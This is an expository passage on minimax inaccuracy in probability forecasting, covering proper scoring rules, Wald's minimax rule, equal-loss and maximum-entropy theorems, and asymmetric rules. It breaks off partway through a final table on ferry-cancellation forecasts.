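# Minimax Inaccuracy: Probability Forecasts Without a Reliable Prior

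## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and the worst case

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number from 0 to 1. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain, and forecasting tournaments collect them on political and economic questions. Since the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians have developed scoring rules to grade them once the outcome is known. Most of this theory concerns a forecaster who already has a probability in mind and needs a reason to report it honestly. Minimax inaccuracy is meant for a forecaster who has no probability they trust. Under this approach, the forecaster chooses the number whose worst possible penalty is smallest.

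Suppose a planetary scientist has to give a number for the probability that the first water sample from beneath the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, will contain living cells. Nobody has taken such a sample, so there is no base rate (the frequency of the event in similar past cases). There are models of how life begins, but the scientist has no reason to believe one over the rest. The scientist also has no prior (a probability from before the evidence comes in) that they would be willing to defend.

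Forecasters should report their credence, which is the philosophical term for a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the term, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. Forecasters may report a probability that differs from their credence, so scoring rules need some care.

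### Loss and the two common rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. In this report the number is always a penalty, called the loss or (in philosophy) the inaccuracy of the forecast, so lower is better. It is also common to treat scores as rewards to maximise, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) do in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, but most of the more recent literature uses penalties, according to Waghmare and Ziegel's (2025) review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

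Let q be the forecast probability of an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss is the squared error, (x − q)². The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome: −ln q if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two public forecasting sites: Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier loss, and Metaculus, which uses the log loss.

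| Forecast | Brier loss, event happens | Brier loss, event does not happen | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

A forecast of 0.5 has the same loss whether or not the event happens. Raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the Brier loss by about 0.01 if the event happens and increases it by 0.17 if it does not. The same change reduces log loss by 0.095 or increases it by 2.303. Brier loss never exceeds 1, while log loss has no upper limit and is infinite if the forecast is 1 and the event does not happen.

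Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the squared-error rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version adds up the squared errors over every category, so a forecast of 0.9 for rain receives one penalty for the error on "rain" and an equal one for the error on "no rain", and the score runs from 0 to 2. This is twice the score from counting the error only once, so the two versions rank forecasts identically, but published figures often don't state which version they use. From here on, Brier loss on a yes/no question is (x − q)², with a maximum of 1. For a question with three or more possible outcomes, it is the sum of the squared errors over all of them.

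### Strictly proper rules

Brier worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score well instead of which was right. Some natural-looking scoring rules reward this. For example, if the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, |x − q|, a forecaster with credence 0.7 who reports 0.7 expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 1 lowers the expected loss to 0.3, so the forecaster does better by pretending to be certain.

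A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who has a definite probability minimizes expected loss by reporting it. The rule is strictly proper if reporting any other number gives a higher expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

Brier loss is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. If the forecaster's probability is p and the report is q, the expected loss is

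p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Log loss passes the same test. Its expected value, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), decreases as q rises towards p and increases once q exceeds p.

The proof begins by taking an expectation, which requires p, and the scientist with the Europa question has no p. A strictly proper rule gives people a reason to disclose a probability they already have, but it gives no guidance to those without one, because the report with the least expected loss is undefined until they have a probability.

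Brier advised forecasters without skill to fall back on climatology, the long-run frequency of rain at that place and season. In a worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Converted to the one-question convention, the average loss of the actual forecasts was 0.095. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have averaged 0.21, a slightly wrong climatological figure of 0.2 would have averaged 0.22, and a constant 0.5 would have averaged 0.25. Even an imperfect base rate therefore gives a lower loss than 0.5 in this example, but forecasters can follow the advice only if records have been kept.

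### Entropy and tangent lines

Someone who knows the true probability p of a yes/no event and reports it (q = p) has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p). This expected loss is the entropy of the scoring rule. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. For log loss, the entropy is Shannon entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), whose maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) defines entropy in this way for any decision problem with a loss function, as a measure of the uncertainty in a distribution.

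Entropy is always a concave function of p, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. For any fixed report q, the expected loss is a straight line in p. Entropy is the lowest value of these lines at each p, and the lower edge of a collection of straight lines is concave.

The construction also works in reverse, so any concave curve over the interval from 0 to 1 can be used to make a proper rule. The tangent line to the curve at q gives the losses for a report of q. Its height at p = 1 is the loss if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the loss if it does not.

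For example, at a report of 0.9, the Brier curve p(1 − p) has height 0.09 and slope 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8. The tangent at that point falls to 0.01 at p = 1 and rises to 0.81 at p = 0, which are the two Brier losses in the table. In general, the tangent at a report of q has heights (1 − q)² and q² at those two ends, so the curve determines the whole scoring rule.

A forecaster who holds p and reports q has an expected loss equal to the height at p of the tangent drawn at q. The curve is concave, so no tangent falls below it, and the tangent at p touches it at p. No report therefore has a lower expected loss than p, which makes the result proper. With a credence of 0.6, reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.33, while reporting 0.6 gives 0.24. The gap of 0.09 is (0.9 − 0.6)², the last term in the proof above. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes this gap geometrically as the Bregman divergence,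 a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under a mild regularity condition, every proper rule arises from such a curve, and that the strictly proper rules are those whose curves are strictly concave, meaning they have no straight stretches. (They work with rewards, so their curves are convex.) For example, a rule that gives a penalty of 1 if the forecaster favoured the wrong outcome and 0 otherwise is proper but not strictly proper. Its entropy is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which graphs as two straight lines meeting at p = 0.5. All reports above 0.5 share one tangent, so a forecaster with credence 0.9 expects the same penalty whether they report 0.9 or 0.6.

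The choice among strictly proper rules is partly a choice about which errors matter. The Brier curve has a constant second derivative of −2, while the log curve's is −1/(p(1 − p)), or about −101 at p = 0.01. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, call this choice a value judgment, since someone who picks the log rule treats 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different probabilities and someone who picks the Brier rule treats them as nearly the same. If the event happens, those two forecasts have Brier losses of 0.980 and 0.998 but log losses of 4.6 and 6.9.

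### Wald's minimax rule

Statistics already had a way to choose without a prior. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered an experimenter who must pick a procedure without knowing which of several probability distributions is the true one. Each procedure has a risk under each distribution, roughly its expected loss if that distribution is true. An experimenter with a prior over the distributions can use it to average each procedure's risks and pick the procedure with the lowest average. Wald observed that in many problems no such prior exists, or the experimenter does not know it. The experimenter can then use the minimax rule, which is to pick the procedure whose highest risk is lowest.

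For a single forecast, the rule requires only the losses and a list of possible outcomes. In the table, the worst Brier losses are 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, 0.81 for 0.9 and 0.9801 for 0.99, so 0.5 is the minimax choice among those three. The worst-case loss is the same whether the adversary picks the outcome or its probability p, because expected loss is linear in p and, when p can be anything from 0 to 1, reaches its maximum at p = 0 or p = 1.

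Risk aversion also links expected loss to worst-case loss. Ordinary propriety assumes a forecaster who cares only about the average. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the corresponding theory for forecasters who also dislike variation in what they receive, with a parameter θ for the strength of that dislike. Suppose such a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 and is scored by the Brier loss. With exponential utility, the best report works out to about 0.82 when θ = 1 and about 0.59 when θ = 10. As θ grows, the report approaches 0.5 for any credence between 0 and 1. The minimax rule can be seen as this limit, in which only the worst outcome counts.

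Wald defended the rule cautiously. The mathematics came from John von Neumann's theory of two-person games, with Nature as the opponent. Wald conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but since Nature's choice is unknown, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. He also studied minimax procedures because the theory helped him prove results about complete classes. A set of procedures is a complete class if, for every procedure outside the set, it contains one whose risk is never higher and is sometimes lower. He showed too that under weak conditions a minimax procedure is the best procedure for some prior, the least favourable one. The minimax theorem makes this connection exact.

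One of Wald's examples illustrates the objection. A buyer must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods without knowing the share of defectives. Suppose accepting a bad lot costs 10 and rejecting a good one costs 2 (illustrative figures), and the buyer must decide without inspecting the lot or tossing a coin. The worst case is 10 for accepting and 2 for rejecting, so the minimax buyer rejects. If only one lot in a thousand is bad, rejecting every lot costs about 2 per lot, while accepting every lot would cost 0.01. A buyer with even a rough idea that bad lots are rare should not use minimax in this form. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure* warns more generally that the procedure with the lower maximum risk is sometimes the wrong one to follow, and Grünwald and Dawid, whose theorems do most to connect minimax with entropy, decline to advocate it.

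### Three ways to arrive at 50%

A forecast of 0.5 does not show how much the forecaster knows. Someone who has watched a coin land heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses will say 0.5 for the next toss, with good reason. A historian asked whether an ambassador was in Paris on a certain day might also say 0.5, because the evidence is balanced between two equally credible letters, one placing the ambassador in Paris and the other in London. The Europa scientist may say 0.5 because they have no evidence that favours either answer. This last condition is called prior ignorance, which means that before seeing the evidence, a person has no probability they have reason to rely on.

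All three will have a Brier loss of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693, whatever happens. They differ in whether they can compare 0.5 with other reports. The coin-watcher can calculate that a report of 0.9 has an expected Brier loss of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and so has a reason to prefer 0.5. The historian can do the same calculation using a personal credence instead of a measured frequency. The scientist cannot calculate an expected loss. If the chance of finding cells is really 0.9, a report of 0.5 has an expected Brier loss 0.16 higher than that of a forecaster who knew the chance. Decision theorists call this difference regret. If the chance is really 0.5, the regret is zero.

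New evidence also affects the three cases differently. Ten heads in a row move the coin's recorded frequency only from 50% to 50.05%, while a single hotel bill from Paris might settle the historian's question. A discovery of cells on another moon should matter to the scientist, but how much depends on how closely the two moons' prospects for life are linked, which the scientist also does not know. The coin-watcher can also be very confident that the chance of heads is not 0.2, whereas the scientist cannot rule out any chance from 0 to 1.

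## Which credence has the smallest worst-case inaccuracy

The Europa scientist cannot calculate an expected loss, but they can compare worst cases. Under Brier loss, reporting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 whether or not the sample contains cells. Reporting 0.6 gives a loss of 0.36 if it contains none, and reporting 0.4 gives the same loss if it contains some. Any move away from 0.5 increases the loss in one of the two cases, so 0.5 is the minimax credence. The same is true of log loss but not of every strictly proper rule, and for one fairly natural rule the minimax credence is about 0.37.

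### The equal-loss theorem

If a strictly proper rule gives a credence c the same loss, K, in every outcome, then c is the only minimax credence.

To prove this, take any other report r and average its losses over the outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability in c. The same average for c is K, because c loses K in every outcome. Strict propriety means that c has a lower average loss under these weights than any other report, so the average for r is above K. Therefore r loses more than K in at least one outcome, and its worst-case loss is higher than c's.

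With Brier loss on a yes/no question, c is 0.5 and K is 0.25. A rival report of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.41 under these weights, so at least one of its two losses must exceed 0.25.

The proof uses c only as a set of weights that nobody has to believe, so it doesn't require the probability that the scientist lacks. The conclusion is about the losses of r, and it holds whatever the real chance of finding cells is.

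Grünwald and Dawid use the same steps for log loss, and call a report with equal losses an "equalizer rule". They also show that c is the distribution with the highest entropy. Entropy is the expected loss from reporting the true probability. That is no more than the expected loss from reporting c, which is always K, so entropy is never above K, and at c it equals K. For a yes/no question, c is the peak of the entropy curve. The tangent there is horizontal, so the two losses it gives are equal.

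For yes/no questions, an equal-loss credence exists under any continuous rule that gives perfect forecasts a loss of zero. As the credence goes from 0 to 1, the loss if the event happens falls to zero and the loss if it doesn't happen rises from zero, so the two curves must cross. Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, calls the crossing point the risk-free credence, because anyone who holds it knows in advance how inaccurate they will be. He measures the risk of any other credence by the area between the two loss curves, from the crossing point to that credence. Under a strictly proper rule, this area equals the entropy at its peak minus the entropy at that credence. With Brier loss, a credence of 0.8 has a risk of 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

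### Symmetric rules and uniform credences

A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the outcomes' names, and moving the credences with them, leaves the loss unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls this property Extensionality. The uniform credence gives 1/n to each of n outcomes, so swapping names doesn't change it, and its loss under a symmetric rule is the same in every outcome. If the rule is also strictly proper, the uniform credence is the unique minimax choice by the equal-loss theorem.

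The guaranteed Brier loss is (1 − 1/n)² for the outcome that occurs plus 1/n² for each of the other n − 1 outcomes, which comes to 1 − 1/n. The guaranteed log loss is −ln(1/n), or ln n.

| Number of outcomes | Credence in each | Brier loss, summed over outcomes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.303 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.605 |

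For two outcomes, the summed Brier loss is twice the one-question figure of 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster knows only the names of the three candidates in an election. Credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a Brier loss of 0.54 if the favoured candidate wins and 0.74 if either of the others does. The uniform credence gives a loss of 0.667 whoever wins. Slightly favouring one candidate could therefore reduce the loss by 0.127 or increase it by 0.073, and a forecaster who minimises worst-case loss considers only the possible increase.

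This result is the main mathematical step in Richard Pettigrew's 2016 argument for the Principle of Indifference, the norm that, without evidence, every possibility should get the same credence. (He has since rejected the argument, as he explains in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (Pettigrew 2021).) According to *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity* (Pettigrew 2021), the argument combines two conditions on the measure of inaccuracy, named Egalitarianism and Rendering Indifference Immodest, with a decision rule under which a credence function is irrational if some alternative has a lower worst-case inaccuracy. Together, they rule out every credence function except the uniform distribution.

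The equal-loss proof needs two properties, which match those names:

- The uniform credence is equally inaccurate in every possible world.
- Someone who holds the uniform credence expects every alternative to be more inaccurate. (Philosophers call a credence immodest when its holder expects it to do better than any alternative.)

Both properties concern only the uniform credence, so together they are weaker than symmetry plus strict propriety. On a yes/no question, the cubed error |x − q|³ has both properties and its minimax credence is still 0.5, although it is not a proper rule. For example, a forecaster with credence 0.7 minimizes expected error by reporting about 0.60.

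Dropping the second property can lead to absurd results. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) describes an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball, from which someone will draw one at random. He measures inaccuracy by adding up the absolute differences between credence and truth for the three colours. Whichever ball is drawn, a credence of 1/3 in each colour scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while a credence of zero in each scores 1. A forecaster who minimises worst-case inaccuracy would therefore prefer to be certain that the ball has none of the three colours.

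Log loss has a related weakness, since it depends only on the credence in the outcome that occurred. Pettigrew points out that someone who gave credence 1 to every outcome would do better than any forecaster whose credences sum to 1. The figure of ln n therefore holds only if credences are required to sum to 1.

### A rule whose minimax credence is 1/e

Pettigrew also gives a repaired version, the enhanced log rule, which scores each proposition separately and stays strictly proper without that restriction. With 1 subtracted from the loss for true propositions, so that perfect forecasts lose nothing, the rule for a report of q is:

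- −ln q − 1 + q if the event happens
- q if it does not

For a forecaster whose credence is p, the expected loss is

p(−ln q − 1 + q) + (1 − p)q = −p ln q − p + q.

The slope of this expression in q is 1 − p/q, which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest only at q = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Substituting q = p gives the rule's entropy, −p ln p.

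The minimax credence is the q at which the two losses are equal. The q on each side cancels, which leaves −ln q − 1 = 0, so q = 1/e, or about 0.368. The guaranteed loss is also 1/e, because the loss when the event does not happen is q. The entropy curve −p ln p peaks at the same point, where its slope, −ln p − 1, is zero.

| Forecast | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Worst case |
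|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.403 | 0.1 | 1.403 |
| 0.25 | 0.636 | 0.25 | 0.636 |
| 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A forecaster with a definite credence has the same reason to report it honestly under this rule as under Brier loss. Only a forecaster without one gets a different answer, 0.368 instead of 0.5, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule.

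### Scoring the event and its negation

The asymmetry disappears if the same rule also scores the forecast for the event's negation, 1 − q. If the event happens, the negation is false and adds a loss of 1 − q. The total is

(−ln q − 1 + q) + (1 − q) = −ln q.

If the event does not happen, the total is −ln(1 − q) by the same reasoning. The two scores therefore add up to log loss, whose minimax credence is one half, and their entropies add up to Shannon entropy. Any other rule would become symmetric in the same way, because swapping the event with its negation only changes the order of the two terms.

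Most forecasting platforms ask for one number on one proposition, so under an asymmetric rule the forecast would depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a platform used the 1/e rule and asked, "Will the ceasefire hold until June?" A forecaster minimizing worst-case inaccuracy would answer 0.368, which implies a 0.632 chance of a breakdown. If the question were "Will the ceasefire break down before June?", the same forecaster would give the breakdown 0.368.

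If the platform asked both questions, a forecaster who treated them separately would answer 0.368 to each and lose 0.736 in total, whatever happened. Answering 0.5 to each would guarantee a total loss of 0.693. A platform that wants an asymmetric rule can avoid the problem by scoring both sides of each question. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus don't need to, because Brier loss and log loss are symmetric when applied to the event alone.

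### Proper rules as mixtures of decisions

Asymmetric rules arise naturally when forecasts guide decisions. In Levinstein's example, Alice has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Being caught in the rain without one is 3 units worse for her than having it, and carrying one on a dry day is 2 units worse than leaving it at home. She does best to take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 2/5.

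This decision is itself a crude scoring rule. With the costs divided by 5, a credence of 2/5 or less has a loss of 3/5 if it rains, and a credence above 2/5 has a loss of 2/5 if it stays dry. Otherwise the loss is zero. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because all credences above 2/5 have the same loss.

Alice may not know which decisions she will face. Each yes/no decision has a threshold t, the credence above which acting is worthwhile. On a common scale, acting needlessly costs t and failing to act when necessary costs 1 − t. If the event happens, a credence of q leads to a mistake at every threshold above q. If it does not happen, q leads to a mistake at every threshold below q. Let w(t) be the weight on threshold t, which reflects how likely such decisions are and how much is at stake in them. The total losses are then:

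- ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from q to 1, if the event happens
- ∫ t w(t) dt, from 0 to q, if it does not

Any choice of weights gives a proper rule, subject to technical limits on how fast the weights grow near 0 and 1. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) established the most general form of this connection, including the converse that essentially every proper rule is a mixture of this kind. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) traces the version for smooth rules to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

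Brier loss weights all thresholds equally. If a bet pays $2 when the event happens, and its price is drawn at random between $0 and $2, the Brier loss of a credence is exactly the average amount a bettor loses by relying on it instead of knowing the outcome. Log loss puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Levinstein thinks this roughly suits his credence that his house will burn down, since 0.01 and 0.0001 would lead him to buy very different insurance. Log loss no longer suits it at the extreme, because one in a million and one in ten million would lead to the same decisions.

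The 1/e rule weights each threshold t by 1/t, so a threshold of 0.01 counts 99 times as much as one of 0.99. Babic examines a milder case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which the loss is (1 − q)³ if the event happens and q²(3 − 2q)/2 if it does not.

| Rule | Weight on threshold t | Minimax credence | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 0.5 | 0.693 |
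| Joyce's rule | 3(1 − t) | 0.423 | 0.192 |
| 1/e rule | 1/t | 0.368 | 0.368 |

At the minimax credence q, the two integrals are equal, so the total weight above q equals the integral of t w(t) over all thresholds. If the total weight is 1, that integral is the average threshold. Joyce's rule, rescaled to have a total weight of 1, has an average threshold of 1/3 and a weight of (1 − q)² above q, so its minimax credence is 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.423.

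Joyce's rule and the 1/e rule both have minimax credences below one half, even though they emphasise low thresholds, where missing an event is the worse mistake. This is because a low credence is enough to clear a low threshold. Under the 1/e rule, someone who reports 0.5 already acts in every decision with a threshold below 0.5, so their remaining loss if the event happens is only 0.193. Their loss from acting needlessly if it doesn't happen is larger, and lowering the report to 0.368 makes the two losses equal. Someone who reports 0.368 under this rule can therefore still take plenty of precautions.

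In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers tested how much the weights matter in practice. Their data came from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a website where members of the public forecast world events. The questions were coded so that "the event happens" always meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict or a new leader. They thought asymmetric rules might suit such questions because people who use the forecasts usually care more about changes.

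One study compared forecasters using a family of scoring rules from Buja and colleagues with weights t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1), where α and β are adjustable. Under Brier loss (α = β = 1, up to a factor of 2), the average forecast beat 519 of 624 individual forecasters. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which heavily penalises low forecasts for changes that do occur, it beat only 333. In a separate comparison of ten people who answered the same 21 questions, the best forecaster under α = 9 and β = 3 came sixth under Brier loss.

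Applying the equal-loss condition to these two asymmetric rules gives minimax credences of about 0.29 and 0.67. Both rules are strictly proper, but Merkle and Steyvers do not recommend the first for general use because it hardly distinguishes between forecasts from 0.7 to 1. A forecaster with no prior could thus report 0.29 or 0.67 on the same question, depending on which decisions the rule's designer had in mind.

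### Constants and baselines

The −1 in the 1/e rule affects which report is minimax. Buja and colleagues note that adding one constant to the loss when the event happens and another when it does not leaves a proper rule proper. The constants are the same for every report, so they cannot change which report has the lowest expected loss, but they can change which has the lowest worst-case loss. Without the −1, the loss is −ln q + q if the event happens and q if it does not, and these are equal only at q = 1. The minimax forecaster would then report 1 and lose 1 either way, because any lower report has a higher worst-case loss, such as 1.193 for a report of 0.5.

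(The missing constant does no harm in Pettigrew's own use of the rule. He adds up the losses over a set of propositions that includes the negation of each, so the same number of them is true in every possible world, and every world gets the same extra amount.)

Requiring perfect forecasts to have zero loss in either outcome would fix the constants. This requirement is natural if the loss measures distance from the truth, but some rules have a different purpose. Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) observed that the rules in use were always symmetric around one half, proposed asymmetric rules as better measures of skill, and applied them to rain forecasts. A forecaster who says 0.1 every day in a place where it rains on one day in ten has an average Brier loss of 0.09, while one who says 0.5 every day in a place where it rains on half the days averages 0.25. Their scores are very different,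 although neither has shown any skill beyond knowing the local base rate.

One remedy is to compare each forecast with a baseline. Merkle and Steyvers describe families of scoring rules with a built-in baseline. The simplest member is, up to scaling, the forecaster's Brier loss minus the baseline's. With a baseline of 0.1 for rain, someone who reports 0.1 has a loss of zero whether or not it rains. Someone who reports 0.5 does better than the baseline by 0.56 if it rains and worse by 0.24 if it stays dry. By the equal-loss theorem, the minimax credence under this rule is 0.1.

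Subtracting the baseline's loss doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, and it gives honest forecasters no reason to alter their reports. But a forecaster who minimizes the worst-case adjusted loss will always report the baseline, so the designer of the rule has in effect supplied the missing prior. The designer can take that prior from weather records if the question is about rain, but has no more evidence than the scientist if it is about cells on Europa.

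## The worst case when the probability is known to lie in a range

Most forecasters know more than the Europa scientist. Suppose a volcanologist has to forecast whether a dormant volcano will erupt in the next ten years. One model puts the chance at 2% and another at 30%, and the volcanologist has no basis for preferring either model or any figure in between. This leaves them with a set of probabilities containing every value from 0.02 to 0.30.

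A worst-case forecaster considers every probability in the set and picks the report whose highest expected loss is lowest. Statisticians call this the gamma-minimax criterion, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes its two extremes. If the set contains a single probability, the forecaster minimizes expected loss, which under a strictly proper rule means reporting that probability. If the set contains every probability, the criterion becomes Wald's minimax rule, and the forecaster reports the minimax credence.

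### The game against Nature

We can treat the problem as a game. The forecaster chooses a report q, and Nature, the imaginary opponent in Wald's theory, chooses a probability p from the set. Nature's gain equals the forecaster's expected loss, L(p, q), from reporting q when the true probability is p.

If Nature chose p first and the forecaster saw the choice, the forecaster would report p and have an expected loss equal to its entropy, H(p). Nature would therefore choose the p in the set with the highest entropy. If the forecaster chose first, Nature would respond with the p in the set that maximizes the expected loss of that report. The forecaster's expected loss is at least as high in the second case, because choosing first is never an advantage.

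The two amounts are equal if the set is closed (it includes its boundary points) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). The maximum-entropy theorem follows. Under a strictly proper rule, the report with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the member of the set with the highest entropy for that rule, and its worst-case expected loss equals that entropy.

Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, proved this for log loss. In his version, an observer chooses a code, nature chooses a distribution, and the observer's loss is the average codeword length. An outcome with probability q gets a codeword of length −log q, so the average length is the expected log loss. Grünwald and Dawid extended the theorem to other loss functions, under regularity conditions that Brier loss and log loss both meet when the number of outcomes is finite. *The Maximum von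 Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) applies the same game to von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum states.

The theorem also gives a reason to choose the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit the available information. Statisticians and physicists had long done this, but they disagreed about why anyone should.

The proof is short for rules whose losses vary continuously with the report. Let p\* be the member of the set with the highest entropy and p any other member. Mix the two, with a small weight λ on p, and call the mixture m. Expected loss is linear in the true probability, so

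H(m) = L(m, m) = (1 − λ) L(p\*, m) + λ L(p, m).

The set is convex, so m belongs to it and H(m) is at most H(p\*). Propriety means that L(p\*, m) is at least H(p\*). Since H(m) is a weighted average of L(p\*, m) and L(p, m), L(p, m) can be at most H(p\*). As λ shrinks to zero, m approaches p\*, so L(p, p\*) is also at most H(p\*). Reporting p\* therefore never gives an expected loss above H(p\*), whichever member of the set is true. Any other report has an expected loss above H(p\*) if p\* is true.

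The theorem requires the set of possible chances to be convex. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9. Both have a Brier entropy of 0.09, but a forecaster who reports 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.73 if the chance is 0.9. The minimax report is 0.5, which isn't in the set. Adding every chance between 0.1 and 0.9 makes the theorem apply without changing the problem, because each report's worst-case expected loss stays the same. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) makes this point for sets of probabilities in general. The volcanologist can therefore treat the probabilities from two models as the ends of a range.

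### The nearest point to one half

For a yes/no event, the entropy curve rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak is at 0.5 for both Brier loss and log loss, so entropy over an interval is highest at the point nearest 0.5. If the probability is known to lie in [0.02, 0.30], the minimax forecast is therefore 0.30.

| Report | Expected Brier loss if the chance is 0.02 | Expected Brier loss if the chance is 0.30 | Worst case |
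|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 0.16 | 0.039 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 0.30 | 0.098 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Expected loss is linear in p, so only the two ends of the range need checking. The midpoint, 0.16, does much better than 0.30 if the chance is 0.02 and only slightly worse if it is 0.30. It also has the smallest worst-case regret. But a forecaster who minimizes worst-case loss ignores how well a report does in the easier case. If the volcanologist were paid according to the Brier loss and used the same criterion, they would announce 0.30 while finding it no more believable than 0.16.

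With the range [0.10, 0.70], the answer is 0.50, with the same guaranteed loss as if the forecaster knew nothing.

Much evidence therefore has no effect on the forecast. If a new survey of the volcano raised the lower end of the range from 0.02 to 0.29, the volcanologist would still report 0.30. A forecaster whose range runs from 0.45 to 0.98 would report 0.50, even though nearly all of that range is above one half. The report changes only if evidence moves the end of the range nearest one half or moves the range across one half.

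Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, treats the second kind of case as a merit. He defends a strong version of the Principle of Indifference, under which anyone whose evidence is compatible with equal credences should adopt them. This result doesn't require the set to be convex, because the reasoning behind the equal-loss theorem works for any set that contains the uniform distribution.

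Under an asymmetric rule, the forecaster still reports the point in the range nearest the rule's peak, but the peak may not be at 0.5. The 1/e rule peaks at about 0.368, so the forecaster reports 0.368 for the range [0.10, 0.70]. The report for [0.02, 0.30] is 0.30 under either kind of rule, because the whole range lies below both 0.368 and 0.5.

### When only the average is known

Partial knowledge can also take the form of an average. Suppose a ferry has two crossings a day, and the operator has published only the average number of cancellations, 0.5 a day. A forecaster who treats 0.5 as the true mean has to give probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 cancellations tomorrow. If a storm always stops both crossings when it stops either, the probabilities are (0.75, 0, 0.25). If the two crossings are never cancelled on the same day, they are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The distributions with a mean of 0.5 are exactly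 these two and their mixtures.

Grünwald and Dawid prove the theorem for a fixed mean by finding a report whose loss rises or falls in a straight line with the outcome. With x for the number of cancellations and μ for the known mean, the steps are:

1. Find a distribution p\* in the set whose loss when x happens is a + bx, for some constants a and b.
2. Under any distribution in the set, the average of x is μ. The expected loss from reporting p\* is therefore always a + bμ. Since p\* is itself in the set, this figure is H(p\*).
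3. No distribution p in the set has a higher entropy. H(p) is the lowest expected loss available when p is true, so it is at most the expected loss from reporting p\*, which is H(p\*).
4. Any other report has an expected loss above H(p\*) when p\* is true, by strict propriety. Its worst case over the set is therefore higher than that of p\*.

The argument extends the equal-loss theorem. The loss from p\* varies by outcome, but its expected value is the same for every distribution with the right mean.

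For log loss, a straight-line loss means −ln p(x) = a + bx, so each probability is a fixed multiple, r, of the one before, and the three probabilities are proportional to 1, r and r². Setting the mean to 0.5 gives 3r² + r − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is r ≈ 0.434. The forecast is therefore about (0.616, 0.268, 0.116).

For Brier loss, the loss when x happens is 1 − 2p(x) plus the sum of the squared probabilities. The sum of the squared probabilities is the same for every x, so the probabilities must lie on a straight line. The only such probabilities that sum to 1 and give x a mean of 0.5 are (0.583, 0.333, 0.083).

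| | No cancellations | One | Two | Expected loss at a mean of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss forecast | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | |
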